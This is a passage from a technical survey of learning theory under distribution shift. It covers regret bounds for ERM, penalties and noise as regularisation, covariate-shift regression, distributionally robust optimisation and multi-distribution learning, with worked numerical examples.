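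Since the loss never changes, a learner with unlimited computing power would find the best model after one round and add no further regret. The only difficulty is computing the minimum of that one function. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the result as an exponential computational gap between interpolation and extrapolation. However, NP-hardness rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and only if P ≠ NP. It also concerns the hardest graphs, so it doesn't imply that a typical training problem is this hard.

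### A lower bound of order √T

In Theorem 4, Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that no learner, even with unlimited computation, can guarantee regret below order √T against a sequence fixed in advance. Together with the upper bound for FTPL, this would show that the optimal rate is of order √T.

The proof starts from prediction with expert advice, a standard problem in online learning. In each round, several experts make forecasts, the learner chooses weights δ for combining them, and a convex loss ℓ measures the error of the combined forecast. In general, no learner can keep its regret relative to the best expert below order √T. For α = 1, the proof turns each round into two strongly convex risks, ½(ℓ + ‖δ‖²) and ‖δ‖². Combining these risks with weights 2 and −1 cancels the ‖δ‖² terms and leaves ℓ. A learner who could keep regret below order √T against bounded affine combinations could therefore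 do the same with expert advice, which is impossible.

But the experts make new forecasts in each round, so the risk that contains ℓ changes too. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' game, nature fixes the domains before the first round, so the reduction gives the adversary more freedom than the game allows. The conclusion is still correct, as an example with three fixed domains will show.

They call the statistical gap between the two games "not too large", with regret of order log T for mixtures and √T for bounded affine combinations. The size of the gap depends on the desired accuracy. Ignoring constants, an average regret of 0.01 per round takes about 650 rounds at the logarithmic rate and 10,000 at the √T rate. For an average of 0.001, the figures are about 9,100 and a million, and few collections of domains are that large.

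### Plain ERM against three fixed domains

The following example, which does not come from any of these papers, tests whether ERM itself reaches the √T rate. A model predicts βz from an input z, with β between −1 and 1, and pays the squared error. The three domains are:

- Left: the label is −z/2, and z² is always ½.
- Middle: the label has no relation to z, z² is always 1, and the squared label averages ⅛.
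- Right: the label is z/2, and z² is always ½.

The risks are (β² + β)/2, β² and (β² − β)/2 respectively, plus a constant of ⅛ that all three share. Because the weights sum to one, this constant adds the same amount to every loss and cancels out of the regret. With α = 1, the adversary can remove the curvature completely:

| Weight on left | Weight on middle | Weight on right | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
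| 2 | −1 | 0 | β |
| 0 | −1 | 2 | −β |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | β/2 |

The adversary can now play the linear losses that made Follow-The-Leader fail earlier: β/2 once, then −β and β in alternation. ERM starts at β = 0, then alternates between −1 and 1, and incurs a loss of 1 in every round after the first. After 1,000 rounds, ERM's total loss is 999 and that of the best fixed model, β = 1, is −0.5, so ERM's regret is 999.5.

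With the penalty (√T/2)β² added to the total loss, the learner plays −S/√T, where S is the slope of the total loss so far, instead of jumping to one end. On this sequence S alternates between ½ and −½, so the learner's choices alternate between about −0.016 and 0.016. Its total loss is 15.8, and its regret is 16.3.

The penalty also works on other sequences. If every loss is β or −β and S never exceeds √T in size, the regret of the penalised learner is exactly

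(T − S²)/(2√T) + |S|,

where S is the final slope. This is at most √T, or 31.6 for 1,000 rounds, and the same limit holds when S goes further and the learner stops at −1 or 1.

No learner can improve on this rate. Suppose the adversary tosses a fair coin before each round to choose between β and −β. Any learner's expected total loss is then zero. The best fixed model in hindsight is at one end of the range and gains |S|, where S is the sum of the random signs. This gain averages about √(2T/π), or 25.2 for 1,000 rounds. Every learner's expected regret equals this average, so every learner has at least that much regret on some fixed sequence. This proves the √T lower bound with domains that never change, which fills the gap in the reduction from expert advice.

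| Learner and sequence | Regret after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| Any learner, average over random signs | 25.2 |
| Plain ERM, alternating signs after β/2 | 999.5 |
| Penalised ERM, alternating signs after β/2 | 16.3 |
| Penalised ERM, any sequence of β and −β | at most 31.6 |

Plain ERM does as well as any other learner on random signs, but an orderly sequence can make it fail. Minimax optimality depends on the worst sequence, so the claim that "ERM remains minimax optimal" is false for unmodified ERM. It is true, up to a constant factor, for a suitably perturbed or penalised version. The abstract of the same paper is more careful and attributes optimality to "ERM—or a noisy variant".

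The claim that regularisation is essential holds in this game, since the penalty changes the growth of the regret from T to √T. But the penalty is small: spread over 1,000 rounds, it comes to 0.016β² per round, and less in longer games. Rosenfeld and colleagues also offer the theorem as justification for the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, although those experiments use finite training data and the game uses exact risks.

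A penalty is enough here because the loss is convex in β under every permitted weighting. The coefficient of β² is (1 + w)/2, where w is the weight on the middle domain, and it is never negative because w can't go below −1. In the game of Theorem 2, the losses are concave and a penalised learner is as predictable as plain ERM, so the learner needs noise.

### How noise acts as a penalty

When the losses are linear, adding noise can give the same expected regret as adding a penalty. In the three-domain game, suppose the learner adds a random number u, drawn uniformly between −√T and √T, to the slope S and then follows the leader, playing −1 if S + u is positive and 1 if it is negative. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the probability of playing 1 is 49.2% when S = ½ and 50.8% when S = −½. For plain ERM, these probabilities are 0% and 100% respectively. The learner's average choice is −S/√T, which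 is what the penalised learner plays. Since the losses are linear, the expected regret is the same.

Abernethy, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Online Linear Optimization via Smoothing*, explain why. The best fixed model gains |S|, and the graph of |S| has a sharp corner at zero. ERM jumps from one end to the other whenever S crosses that corner. Noise replaces |S| by its average over nearby values, which rounds the corner off. For uniform noise between −c and c, the rounded function near zero is

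(S² + c²)/(2c).

The smoothed function exceeds |S| by at most c/2, and its curvature adds at most 1/(2c) to the regret in each round. The regret is thus at most c/2 + T/(2c), which is smallest at c = √T, where it equals √T. A penalty smooths the corner of |S| in the same way as noise. Abernethy and colleagues therefore call penalties explicit regularisation and noise implicit regularisation. They prove that, with one parameter, every strongly convex penalty has a matching noise distribution, and every continuous noise distribution with a finite mean has a matching penalty.

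Noise can also be seen as imaginary data. In *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the learner "hallucinates" a random payoff for each action before the first round and then follows the leader. For ERM, this amounts to adding one imaginary domain to the training data.

Suggala and Netrapalli (2020), in *Follow the Perturbed Leader*, prove that for convex losses, a learner who plays the average of the perturbed choices is always equivalent to some penalised learner. For example, uniform noise corresponds to a squared penalty when each parameter has its own fixed range. The converse fails with several parameters, because some penalties then have no matching noise distribution. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a regret bound for uniform noise that is n^(1/4) times the bound for ordinary gradient descent, where n is the number of parameters. For a million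 parameters this factor is about 32.

These limits apply to noise whose distribution stays fixed throughout the game. Wei (2026), in *Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits*, lets the noise adapt to past rounds, in a harder setting where the learner sees only the reward of the action it took. Choosing between two nearly identical actions requires a different amount of noise than choosing between two very different ones, and Wei constructs a set of actions on which no fixed distribution has the stability that the standard analysis of penalties relies on. Wei uses Gaussian noise that grows in the directions where past reward estimates were large, and obtains regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for general sets of actions. Earlier versions of follow-the-perturbed-leader achieved only T^(2/3) at that level of generality.

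The equivalence also depends on averaging the learner's random choices, which is guaranteed not to increase the expected loss only when the loss is convex. For the loss 1.5β² − β⁴ from Theorem 2, β = 2 and β = −2 both give −10, but their average, β = 0, gives 0. A learner facing such losses must play one of its random choices rather than their average, and adding a penalty cannot replace this randomness.

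### Weights that describe no dataset

The theorems allow any bounded affine combination as a loss that a learner might face. No learner could face the combination in Theorem 2, because squared errors can't average −10. The weights 2 and −1 give probabilities of −⅓ and −⅔ to the two kinds of case that occur only in the second domain. The same problem arises whenever a domain with a negative weight contains cases that the other domains lack. For example, if only one hospital uses a certain scanner, no new hospital can correspond to a combination that gives that hospital a negative weight. In the three-domain example, the weights (2, −1, 0) are also impossible, because they describe an input that is always zero yet covaries with the label.

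Negative weights can describe a real distribution, as they do for Colored MNIST. If the adversary could use only weights that describe real distributions, ERM's regret would again be of order log T, provided that the loss on every case has at least some fixed amount of curvature and the slopes stay bounded. The game's definition requires a strongly convex loss, but the curvature must hold for each case because the risk on a real distribution is an average of the losses on individual cases. Under these assumptions, the obstacles in Theorems 2 to 4 come entirely from combinations that no dataset could produce.

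ERM can still need a penalty with real data if the loss has no curvature. Suppose the label is always 1 in one domain and always −1 in another, and the loss is the absolute error |β − y|. For β between −1 and 1 the two risks are 1 − β and 1 + β, so ordinary mixtures are enough to produce the alternating sequence on which plain ERM fails. Rosenfeld and colleagues think that the statistical gap between interpolation and extrapolation might disappear for general convex losses, and this example supports that view.

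They also doubt that reweighting is the right model of new domains. In their theory, no method improves on ERM or its noisy variant, but in practice ERM often fails under distribution shift, so they infer that real shifts involve more than new weights on old domains. They think reweighting may suit known subpopulations whose proportions change, but "might not be appropriate for the more general study of extrapolation". They suggest that other restrictions on the adversary could allow stronger guarantees.

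## Sample theory for a single source

In the repeated games, the learner saw exact risks, so it could not overfit. In sample theory, it has n noisy examples from a source distribution and is tested on a different target distribution. Its goal is to minimise the excess risk on the target. ERM is minimax-optimal in some of these problems and far from optimal in others, even when its model class contains the true model.

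### Regression with a bounded likelihood ratio

*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) studies covariate shift, where the inputs have density p in the source and q in the target, and the label in both is f\*(x) plus noise of variance σ². The error of an estimate is its average squared distance from f\* over target inputs. The paper assumes that the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) never exceeds a number B, so no kind of input is more than B times as common in the target as in the source. With B = 1 there is no shift. If the source were the Waterbirds training set and the target only its rare waterbirds on land, B would be about 86.

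Their main method is kernel ridge regression. It writes a candidate function as a weighted sum of fixed functions, f = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …, which typically run from smooth to rapidly varying. It measures the size of f by

‖f‖² = θ₁²/μ₁ + θ₂²/μ₂ + …,

where the positive numbers μⱼ, called eigenvalues, shrink as j grows. If μⱼ = 1/j², for instance, the tenth function costs 100 times as much as the first for the same weight. The estimate is the f that minimises

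(1/n) · [(f(x₁) − y₁)² + … + (f(xₙ) − yₙ)²] + λ‖f‖².

This is ERM with an explicit penalty of strength λ. The sum may have infinitely many terms, but a computer can still find the best f by solving n linear equations. This is possible because the best f is always a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the n training inputs, where the kernel, K(x, x′) = μ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + μ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x′) + …, measures how similar two inputs are.

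### The best penalty shrinks as the shift grows

Theorem 1 of Ma and colleagues bounds the target error of this estimate, with high probability, by

4λB‖f\*‖² + 80σ²B · (log n / n) · Σⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λB),

provided that λ is at least of order 1/n. The first term is the squared bias, the error from shrinking the estimate towards zero. It contains B because the source may show some feature of the input in only one example in B. The data then pull on that feature's weight B times less strongly, while the penalty pulls as hard as ever.

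The second term is the variance, the error from fitting noise. Each fraction in the sum is near 1 when μⱼ is well above λB and near 0 when μⱼ is well below it, so the sum roughly counts the functions that the penalty barely shrinks. Apart from the logarithm, each of these functions adds about σ²B/n to the error, as it would without a shift if there were only n/B examples.

Take μⱼ = 1/j² and ‖f\*‖ = 1, and write δ² for λB. About 1/δ functions are free, so the bound is of order δ² + σ²B log n/(nδ). The two terms balance when δ³ = σ²B log n/n, which gives

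λ = B^(−1/3) · (σ² log n / n)^(2/3), with an error of order (σ²B log n / n)^(2/3).

The best penalty therefore falls by a factor of ten when B rises by a factor of 1,000. If only D eigenvalues are positive, as in linear regression with D inputs, the recommended penalty does not depend on B, and the error is of order σ²BD log n/n.

Theorem 2 of Ma and colleagues shows that no method can do much better. They construct a source in which the input is zero with probability 1 − 1/B and otherwise follows the target distribution. An input of zero carries no information about f\*, so only about n/B examples are useful. Every method then has a worst-case error of at least order (σ²B/n)^(2/3) over functions of norm at most 1. The penalised estimate matches this rate up to a logarithmic factor without weighting the examples, and choosing λ requires only the bound B, not the likelihood ratio itself.

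### A constraint that regularises too much

Another way to regularise ERM is to minimise the average training loss over all functions with ‖f‖ ≤ 1, the smallest norm ball guaranteed to contain the true function f\* when ‖f\*‖ = 1. This method is also minimax-optimal without covariate shift, but Theorem 3 shows that it can fail under covariate shift. With σ² = 1, eigenvalues of at most 1/j², and B between order (log n)² and order n^(2/3), its worst-case error is at least order B³/n² for some source and target.

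For a million examples and B = 10,000, B³/n² is 1, while (B/n)^(2/3), the rate for the penalised estimate, is about 0.05. An error of order 1 is as bad as ignoring the data, because predicting zero everywhere has an error of 1 when the truth is φ₁. These figures omit constants and logarithms, and the constants in Theorem 1 are too large for it to guarantee anything at this sample size.

In that example x has n coordinates. Under the target, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The source differs only in the first coordinate, which is zero except with probability 1/B. The true function is f\*(x) = x₁, whose squared norm is 1, the largest the constraint allows. ERM could reduce its training error by using the other coordinates to fit noise, but only if it shrinks the first coefficient. This shrinkage adds little error on the source, where x₁ is nearly always zero, but B times as much on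 the target.

Ma and colleagues explain the failure geometrically. ERM projects the data onto the ball, finding the nearest point in it. Projecting onto a convex set that contains the truth cannot increase the distance to the truth, as long as distance is measured the same way throughout. Here distance is measured under the source distribution during training and under the target distribution at test time, so this guarantee does not apply.

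The table below gives approximate target errors in this example for n = 10⁶. The values come from solving for each estimate with the noise terms replaced by their averages, not from the paper. The adjusted penalty is B^(−1/3)n^(−2/3), and the unadjusted penalty is n^(−2/3).

| B | ERM with ‖f‖ ≤ 1 | Penalty adjusted to B | Penalty suited to B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |
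| 100 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Without a shift, constrained ERM does best. At B = 10,000, it sets the first coefficient to about 0.49 instead of 1, and noise takes up three quarters of its allowed squared norm. The adjusted penalty sets that coefficient to about 0.96. Its estimate contains far more noise, with a squared norm of about 79, but most of this noise is in coordinates where it does little harm. In simulations, Ma and colleagues likewise found that the norm of the penalised estimate rose steadily with B.

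The method that performs worse is therefore also regularised. For any given dataset, a norm constraint acts like a penalty of a particular strength, which in the last row is about 22 times the adjusted penalty. A larger norm ball would have worked. So this theorem supports explicit regularisation only if its strength suits the shift. Here a larger shift calls for weaker regularisation, whereas Sagawa and colleagues use strong penalties in neural networks.

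Cross-validation on source data, the usual way of choosing λ, compares errors under the source distribution. In the last row, these are about 0.0001 for the unadjusted penalty and 0.0004 for the adjusted one, so cross-validation would select the unadjusted penalty, even though its error on the target is 20 times as large.

Theorem 3 separates the two methods over a narrower range of B than the table suggests. The quantity B³/n² exceeds (B/n)^(2/3) only when B is above n^(4/7), and the theorem applies only up to B of order n^(2/3). For a million examples, that range is roughly 2,700 to 10,000, although in the example the gap is already clear at B = 100.

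### When the likelihood ratio has no bound

A slight difference in spread can make the likelihood ratio unbounded. If the target and source are normal distributions with the same mean and variances of 1 and 0.9, the ratio grows without limit in the tails, but its second moment under the source is only about 1.006. Ma and colleagues study problems where this second moment is at most V². They multiply each example's loss by its likelihood ratio, which makes the weighted training loss an unbiased estimate of the target loss. A few very large weights could dominate that estimate, so they cap every weight at √(nV²), where n is the number of examples. The cap is about 1,000 for a million examples and V² near 1.

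For eigenvalues 1/j² and functions φⱼ that stay between −1 and 1, this method with a suitable penalty has an error of order (σ²V² log³n/n)^(2/3), which is again minimax-optimal up to logarithmic factors. But it requires the likelihood ratio at every training input, whereas the unweighted method needed only an upper bound on it.

Transfer indices are an alternative to likelihood ratios for measuring how well a source covers a target. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds from them, and also covers learners who have some labelled target data. In many configurations, combining the source and target samples gives essentially the same rate as taking the better of two estimates, one trained on each sample. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) proves that a smooth f\* can't make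 up for poor coverage. When the paper's transfer exponent γ is below 1, γ limits the rate however many derivatives f\* has.

### Unmodified ERM with a correct parametric model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) is much more favourable to ERM. The learner's model has d parameters β and assigns a probability to each label given the input. Maximum likelihood picks the β under which the training labels are most probable. This is ERM with the log loss, and with normally distributed noise it is ordinary least squares. The model is well specified if some β gives the true probabilities.

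The error depends on two matrices, the Fisher information of the source, I_S, and of the target, I_T. Each records how sharply the expected log loss curves around the true β. A large curvature on the source means that the data pin β down well in that direction, and a large curvature on the target means that mistakes in that direction are expensive. Ge and colleagues prove that, once n is large enough, the excess risk on the target is at most of order

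Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n,

up to a logarithm, where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. They also prove that no method can improve on Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n by more than a constant factor in the worst case over true parameters near a given point. Unlike the lower bound of Ma and colleagues, this one applies to the particular source and target at hand.

Suppose that a linear regression has ten inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in the source, and that the target moves the mean by a distance of 5 without changing the variances. The trace is then 5² + 10 = 35, compared with 10 when there is no shift, so the learner needs 3.5 times as many examples for the same error. The likelihood ratio is unbounded and its second moment is e²⁵, or about 70 billion, so a guarantee in terms of V² would be worthless here. The learner does not need examples from the region where the target lies, because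 a straight line fitted in one region holds everywhere when the model is correct.

Weighting cannot help in this setting and may hurt. Ge and colleagues show that it never lowers the leading term of the error bound for maximum likelihood, because uneven weights reduce the effective sample size.

This does not contradict Theorem 3 of Ma and colleagues, although the model class contains the truth in both. The linear regression has ten parameters and no constraint, whereas the hard example for constrained ERM has as many coefficients as training examples and could fit the noise exactly without a constraint. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be nearly well specified, but flexibility also raises the number of parameters, d. The sample size they show to be sufficient for logistic regression grows as d⁴, which is a trillion examples for 1,000 parameters. They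 concede that this threshold may be loose, but their theorem still does not cover a neural network with more parameters than training images.

### When the model class misses the truth

If no β gives the true probabilities, maximum likelihood may converge to the wrong model for the target, however large n is. For example, suppose the label is x², the model predicts βx, and x is either 1 or 2. In the source 90% of the inputs are 1, and in the target 90% are 2. With unlimited source data, ERM converges to β ≈ 1.31, the best value for the source, and its risk on the target is about 1.73. The best β for the target is about 1.97, with a risk of about 0.10. Weighting the source examples by the likelihood ratio, which is 1/9 for x = 1 and 9 for x = 2, gives this β.

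The single-number model in the earlier two-domain example was also misspecified, since no constant could be right in both domains. Unlike a correct model, a misspecified one must be fitted as a compromise between domains, which depends on the proportion of data from each. For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues prove an error bound for weighted maximum likelihood that shrinks as 1/n when the likelihood ratio is bounded. Their proof that it is minimax-optimal covers only a source, target and model class constructed for the purpose, so the general case remains open.

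Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression*, make the weighted kernel method practical for larger datasets. Exact kernel ridge regression on n training inputs takes time of order n³. Their version builds the estimate from similarities to a much smaller number m of those inputs, which reduces the time to order m³ + m²n. In a standard case, m of order √n log n is enough to match the error rate of the full method. They also confirm that unweighted regression attains the same rate in n when the model is well specified, though their bound for it depends more heavily on the largest likelihood ratio.

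They then trained on activity-sensor data from one person and tested on another, with weights estimated from the data.

| Dataset | Unweighted error | Weighted error | Weighted error, reduced method | Training time, full and reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR70+ | 10 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 1,785 s and 89 s |
| HARChildren | 26.6 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 809 s and 8.0 s |
| HHAR | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1,034 s and 6.5 s |
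| WISDM | 7.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 3,364 s and 9.9 s |

Weighting roughly halved the error on three of the four datasets. Either misspecification or a penalty that suited the source better than the target would explain this, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

### An unknown target within a divergence ball

Weighting requires some knowledge of the target. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider a learner who knows only that the target is not too far from the source. They apply DRO to a ball of distributions Q whose f-divergence from the source P is at most ρ. An f-divergence averages f(Q/P) over the source, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. In their family of divergences, f grows like the k-th power of the ratio, for some k > 1. A smaller k penalises large ratios less and so enlarges the ball. The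 relation between label and input may also change, so these shifts are broader than covariate shift.

The worst-case risk has an equivalent form without an adversary:

min over η of η + c · (E[max(loss − η, 0)^k\*])^(1/k\*), with k\* = k/(k − 1),

where c depends on k and ρ. Only losses above the threshold η count, and a larger k\* gives more weight to the most extreme ones. The learner replaces the expectation by an average over the n examples and minimises the result. For bounded losses, Duchi and Namkoong prove that its worst-case risk exceeds the lowest attainable one by at most order n^(−1/max(k\*, 2)), up to logarithms. They also prove that no method can have a better rate for every source distribution.

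| k | k\* | Rate | Value for n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 3 | n^(−1/3) | 0.01 |
| 1.25 | 5 | n^(−1/5) | 0.06 |

Rare events cause the slowdown. The adversary can raise an event of small probability p to a probability of order p^(1/k\*). For k = 1.5, it can turn a one-in-a-million failure into roughly a one-in-a-hundred failure, leaving constants aside. A sample of a million examples may not contain any such failure, so no learner can reliably tell whether such failures occur. This slow rate is the worst case over sources. For a fixed source that satisfies certain smoothness conditions, the parameters converge at the usual rate of 1/√n. How the best rate depends on the number of parameters is still an open question. Duchi and Namkoong regard the choice of ball as the most important limitation of the method.

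In one experiment, they trained digit classifiers on handwritten images, with typed digits as a small minority, and set the same limit on the norm of the model's weights for ERM and DRO. When typed digits made up 10% of the training data, the error on typed digits was 2.1% for ERM and 0.61% for DRO. With no typed digits in training, the errors were 17.35% and 16.78%, because DRO had no typed examples to emphasise. On crime data from US communities, they compared DRO with ordinary penalties on the model's weights. DRO had a similar or slightly higher median error but much smaller errors on the hardest cases, so the penalties did not provide the same protection.

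### Targets that the source never produces

A divergence ball contains only distributions that reweight cases the source produces. The Wasserstein distance also allows new cases, because it measures how far, on average, the data must move to turn one distribution into another. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) use it to bound the excess risk on a particular target, rather than the worst case over a ball.

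If the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit, their bound for ERM contains the term L · d, where d is the distance from source to target. The bounds for every method they study also include a sampling error of order 1/√n and the difference between the lowest attainable risks on the source and the target. DRO over a Wasserstein ball of radius r replaces d with the distance from the target to the ball, but adds a penalty that grows with r. Robust satisficing sets an acceptable average loss, ε above the lowest possible training loss. Among the decisions that meet it, the method chooses the one whose expected loss can rise most slowly above that level as the distribution moves away. This replaces L with a smaller number but adds ε to the bound.

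In their example, the learner chooses x between 0 and 1 and incurs a loss of |1 − xz|, where z is always 1 in the source and always a in the target. ERM chooses x = 1, and its bound is exact. Wasserstein DRO minimises (1 − x) + rx, which is the training loss plus an explicit penalty on x. For any r below 1, it also chooses x = 1. DRO's bound has a smaller shift term than ERM's, but the penalty cancels this reduction.

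Robust satisficing chooses x = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.6 and a = 3, its loss is 0.2, while ERM's is 2. Without a shift, its loss is 0.6 and ERM's is zero. Li and colleagues conclude from their bounds that DRO has the advantage if the learner knows how large the shift is but not its direction, and that robust satisficing can be better if the learner knows the direction but substantially underestimates the size.

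## Sample theory for several sources

A learner with a single source has to guess how the target might differ from it. With labelled data from several domains, a learner can measure how well each model does in each domain and look for one that does well in all of them. The number of examples needed depends on whether the learner can choose which domain each example comes from. If the model will also be used in domains with no training data, the number of training domains matters too.

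### Learning k domains at once

Suppose k hospitals, each a separate domain, want one shared classifier. Let OPT be the lowest worst-domain error that any classifier in the class achieves. The goal is a worst-domain error of at most OPT + ε, with high probability. The VC dimension d again measures how flexible the class is. Learning on one domain takes about d/ε² examples, or only d/ε if some classifier in the class is perfect. These counts and all those below leave out constants and logarithms.

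*Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) starts with the case where one classifier is perfect in every domain. The obvious method is to collect enough examples to learn each domain separately, pool them and run ERM. With k domains, this takes k times as many examples as learning one. The paper's alternative uses the fact that if a classifier's average error over the domains is at most ε/4, its error can exceed ε/2 in at most half of them. The learner can therefore train on a small sample from an even mixture of the domains, test the result in each domain, and train again on the domains where it failed. If the domains are 50 hospitals, about six rounds give every hospital a good classifier.

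These classifiers differ between hospitals, though. To get a single classifier for all domains, Blum and colleagues keep sampling from the domains that already have a good classifier until, in every domain, at least 60% of the classifiers have an error of at most ε/6. They then take a majority vote. When the vote is wrong, at least a sixth of the classifiers that are good in that domain are also wrong, so the error of the vote is at most ε. This takes about ln²k times as many samples as learning one domain, when k is no larger than d. *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) and *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* (Nguyễn and Zakynthinou, 2018) reduced the factor to ln k.

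The problem is harder without a perfect classifier, and the general version is now called multi-distribution learning. For finite classes, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, found an algorithm that needs about (log|H| + k)/ε² examples, where |H| is the number of classifiers, and proved that no algorithm can do substantially better. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*, posed as an open problem whether d could replace log|H|. Within months, Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, achieved (d + k)/ε² up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of k/ε, and Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, achieved it up to logarithmic factors.

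For d = 100, k = 50 and ε = 0.1, the counts are:

| Data collected | Perfect classifier exists | No perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One domain only | d/ε = 1,000 | d/ε² = 10,000 |
| Every domain sampled fully | dk/ε = 50,000 | dk/ε² = 500,000 |
| Samples drawn where needed | (d + k)/ε = 1,500 | (d + k)/ε² = 15,000 |

Going from one domain to 50 raises the number of samples needed by half if the learner can choose where to sample, but multiplies it by 50 if the learner samples every domain fully.

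### ERM against a simulated adversary

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues plays a game against itself. It gives each domain a weight, starting with equal weights, and repeats three steps:

1. Run ERM on the current weighted mixture of domains.
2. Draw a few fresh examples from each domain and measure the new model's error there.
3. Multiply each domain's weight by exp(η · error), for a small step size η, and rescale the weights to sum to one.

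Before step 1, the algorithm collects more training data only if some domain's weight has at least doubled since the last collection. After the T rounds, it outputs one of the T models, chosen at random.

Step 3 is a classic online method called Hedge. It is a form of Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, so the algorithm does include a penalty, but the penalty applies to the domain weights and not to the model. The proof requires only that Hedge has low regret. On any mixture, the best single classifier has an error of at most OPT, so each round's ERM model has an error of at most about OPT on that round's mixture. Low regret means that, averaged over the rounds, the adversary's mixtures were nearly as hard for the models as any fixed domain. After about log k/ε² rounds, the models' average error in every domain is therefore at most about OPT + ε, and this average is the expected error of a model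 drawn at random from them.

The algorithm saves data by reusing it. The number of training examples it needs from a domain is proportional to the highest weight that domain ever reaches. If every domain's weight came close to one at some point, these peaks would add up to about k and the saving would vanish. Zhang and colleagues prove that the peaks add up to no more than a logarithmic factor. This is because Hedge changes the weights slowly. Doubling a weight from ⅛ to ¼ takes about 1/ε² rounds, and the game ends before many domains' weights can make that increase.

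The 15,000 in the table is calculated from the rate, ignoring constants. With the constants in the published algorithm, the training sample alone would exceed eight trillion examples for the same d, k and ε. Zhang and colleagues chose these constants to make the proof work, and the algorithm is impractical with them.

The random choice of model matters as well. Suppose one classifier is always right in domain A and always wrong in domain B, a second does the reverse, and a third is wrong 60% of the time in both. OPT is then 0.6. Choosing between the first two by a coin toss gives an expected error of 0.5 in each domain, which is better than OPT. But whichever classifier is chosen is always wrong in one domain, so the guarantee is useful only if the learner tosses the coin again for each case. (As printed in the conference version, Theorem 4.1 of *On-Demand Sampling* bounds the average of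 each drawn model's own worst-case error, a stronger claim that this example refutes.) A majority vote avoids the randomness, but Haghtalab and colleagues can guarantee only an error of at most 2·OPT + ε for it. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the learner can average the parameters and keep the full guarantee with a single model.

### What pooled ERM needs

Pooled ERM runs once, on fixed proportions of data from each domain, and returns one model from the class. If the class contains a perfect classifier, about dk/ε examples, split evenly across the k domains, are enough to bring the average error down to ε/k. No domain can then have an error above ε.

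ERM can't manage with fewer samples in the worst case. Theorem 4.5 of Blum and colleagues shows that at least dk(1 − δ)/(4ε) samples are needed to guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every classifier that fits the data exactly is good in every domain. In their construction, each domain has d points of its own with a total probability of 2ε, and the correct label is always 0. A classifier may label up to d points 1. If the learner has seen fewer than half of some domain's d points, a classifier that labels all the unseen ones 1 fits the data exactly but has an error above ε in that domain. ERM may return this classifier. A learner that penalised the number of 1s would find the correct classifier at once, but only because the correct classifier in this construction happens to be simple.

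When no classifier is perfect, Theorem 2 of Zhang and colleagues shows that any algorithm that must return a single, non-random classifier from the class needs at least order dk/ε² examples on some problem. This bound applies to pooled ERM, to group DRO, which minimises the worst domain's training error, and even to learners that sample adaptively, so it gives no reason to prefer group DRO to ERM. However, minimising the worst training error does succeed with about dk/ε² examples, whereas pooled ERM may fail with any number because it converges to the best average model, as in the earlier two-domain example.

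### When new data can't be had

On-demand sampling assumes that a learner can get more cases from the source where the model is failing, such as a particular hospital. The Waterbirds training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land, and someone who has only that dataset can't get more.

Collecting data in many small rounds is also slow, and Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, worked out how many rounds are necessary. If a perfect classifier exists, a learner using r rounds needs roughly d·k^(c/r)/ε examples, where c is between 1 and 2, plus a term of order k/ε. Their lower bound uses domains of unequal difficulty. For example, among 100 domains, one might need 10,000 examples, ten might need 1,000 each and 89 might need 100 each, and the learner can find out how difficult a domain is only by sampling it.

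| Rounds of collection | Examples from each domain still unsolved | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 from all 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 from all 100, then 10,000 from 1 | 110,000 |
| 3 | 100 from all 100, then 1,000 from 11, then 10,000 from 1 | 31,000 |

So most of the benefit comes from the first one or two chances to look at the results. When no classifier is perfect, the best known algorithm needs about √k rounds to reach a sample size of (d + k)/ε², while the number of rounds for earlier algorithms grew as 1/ε².

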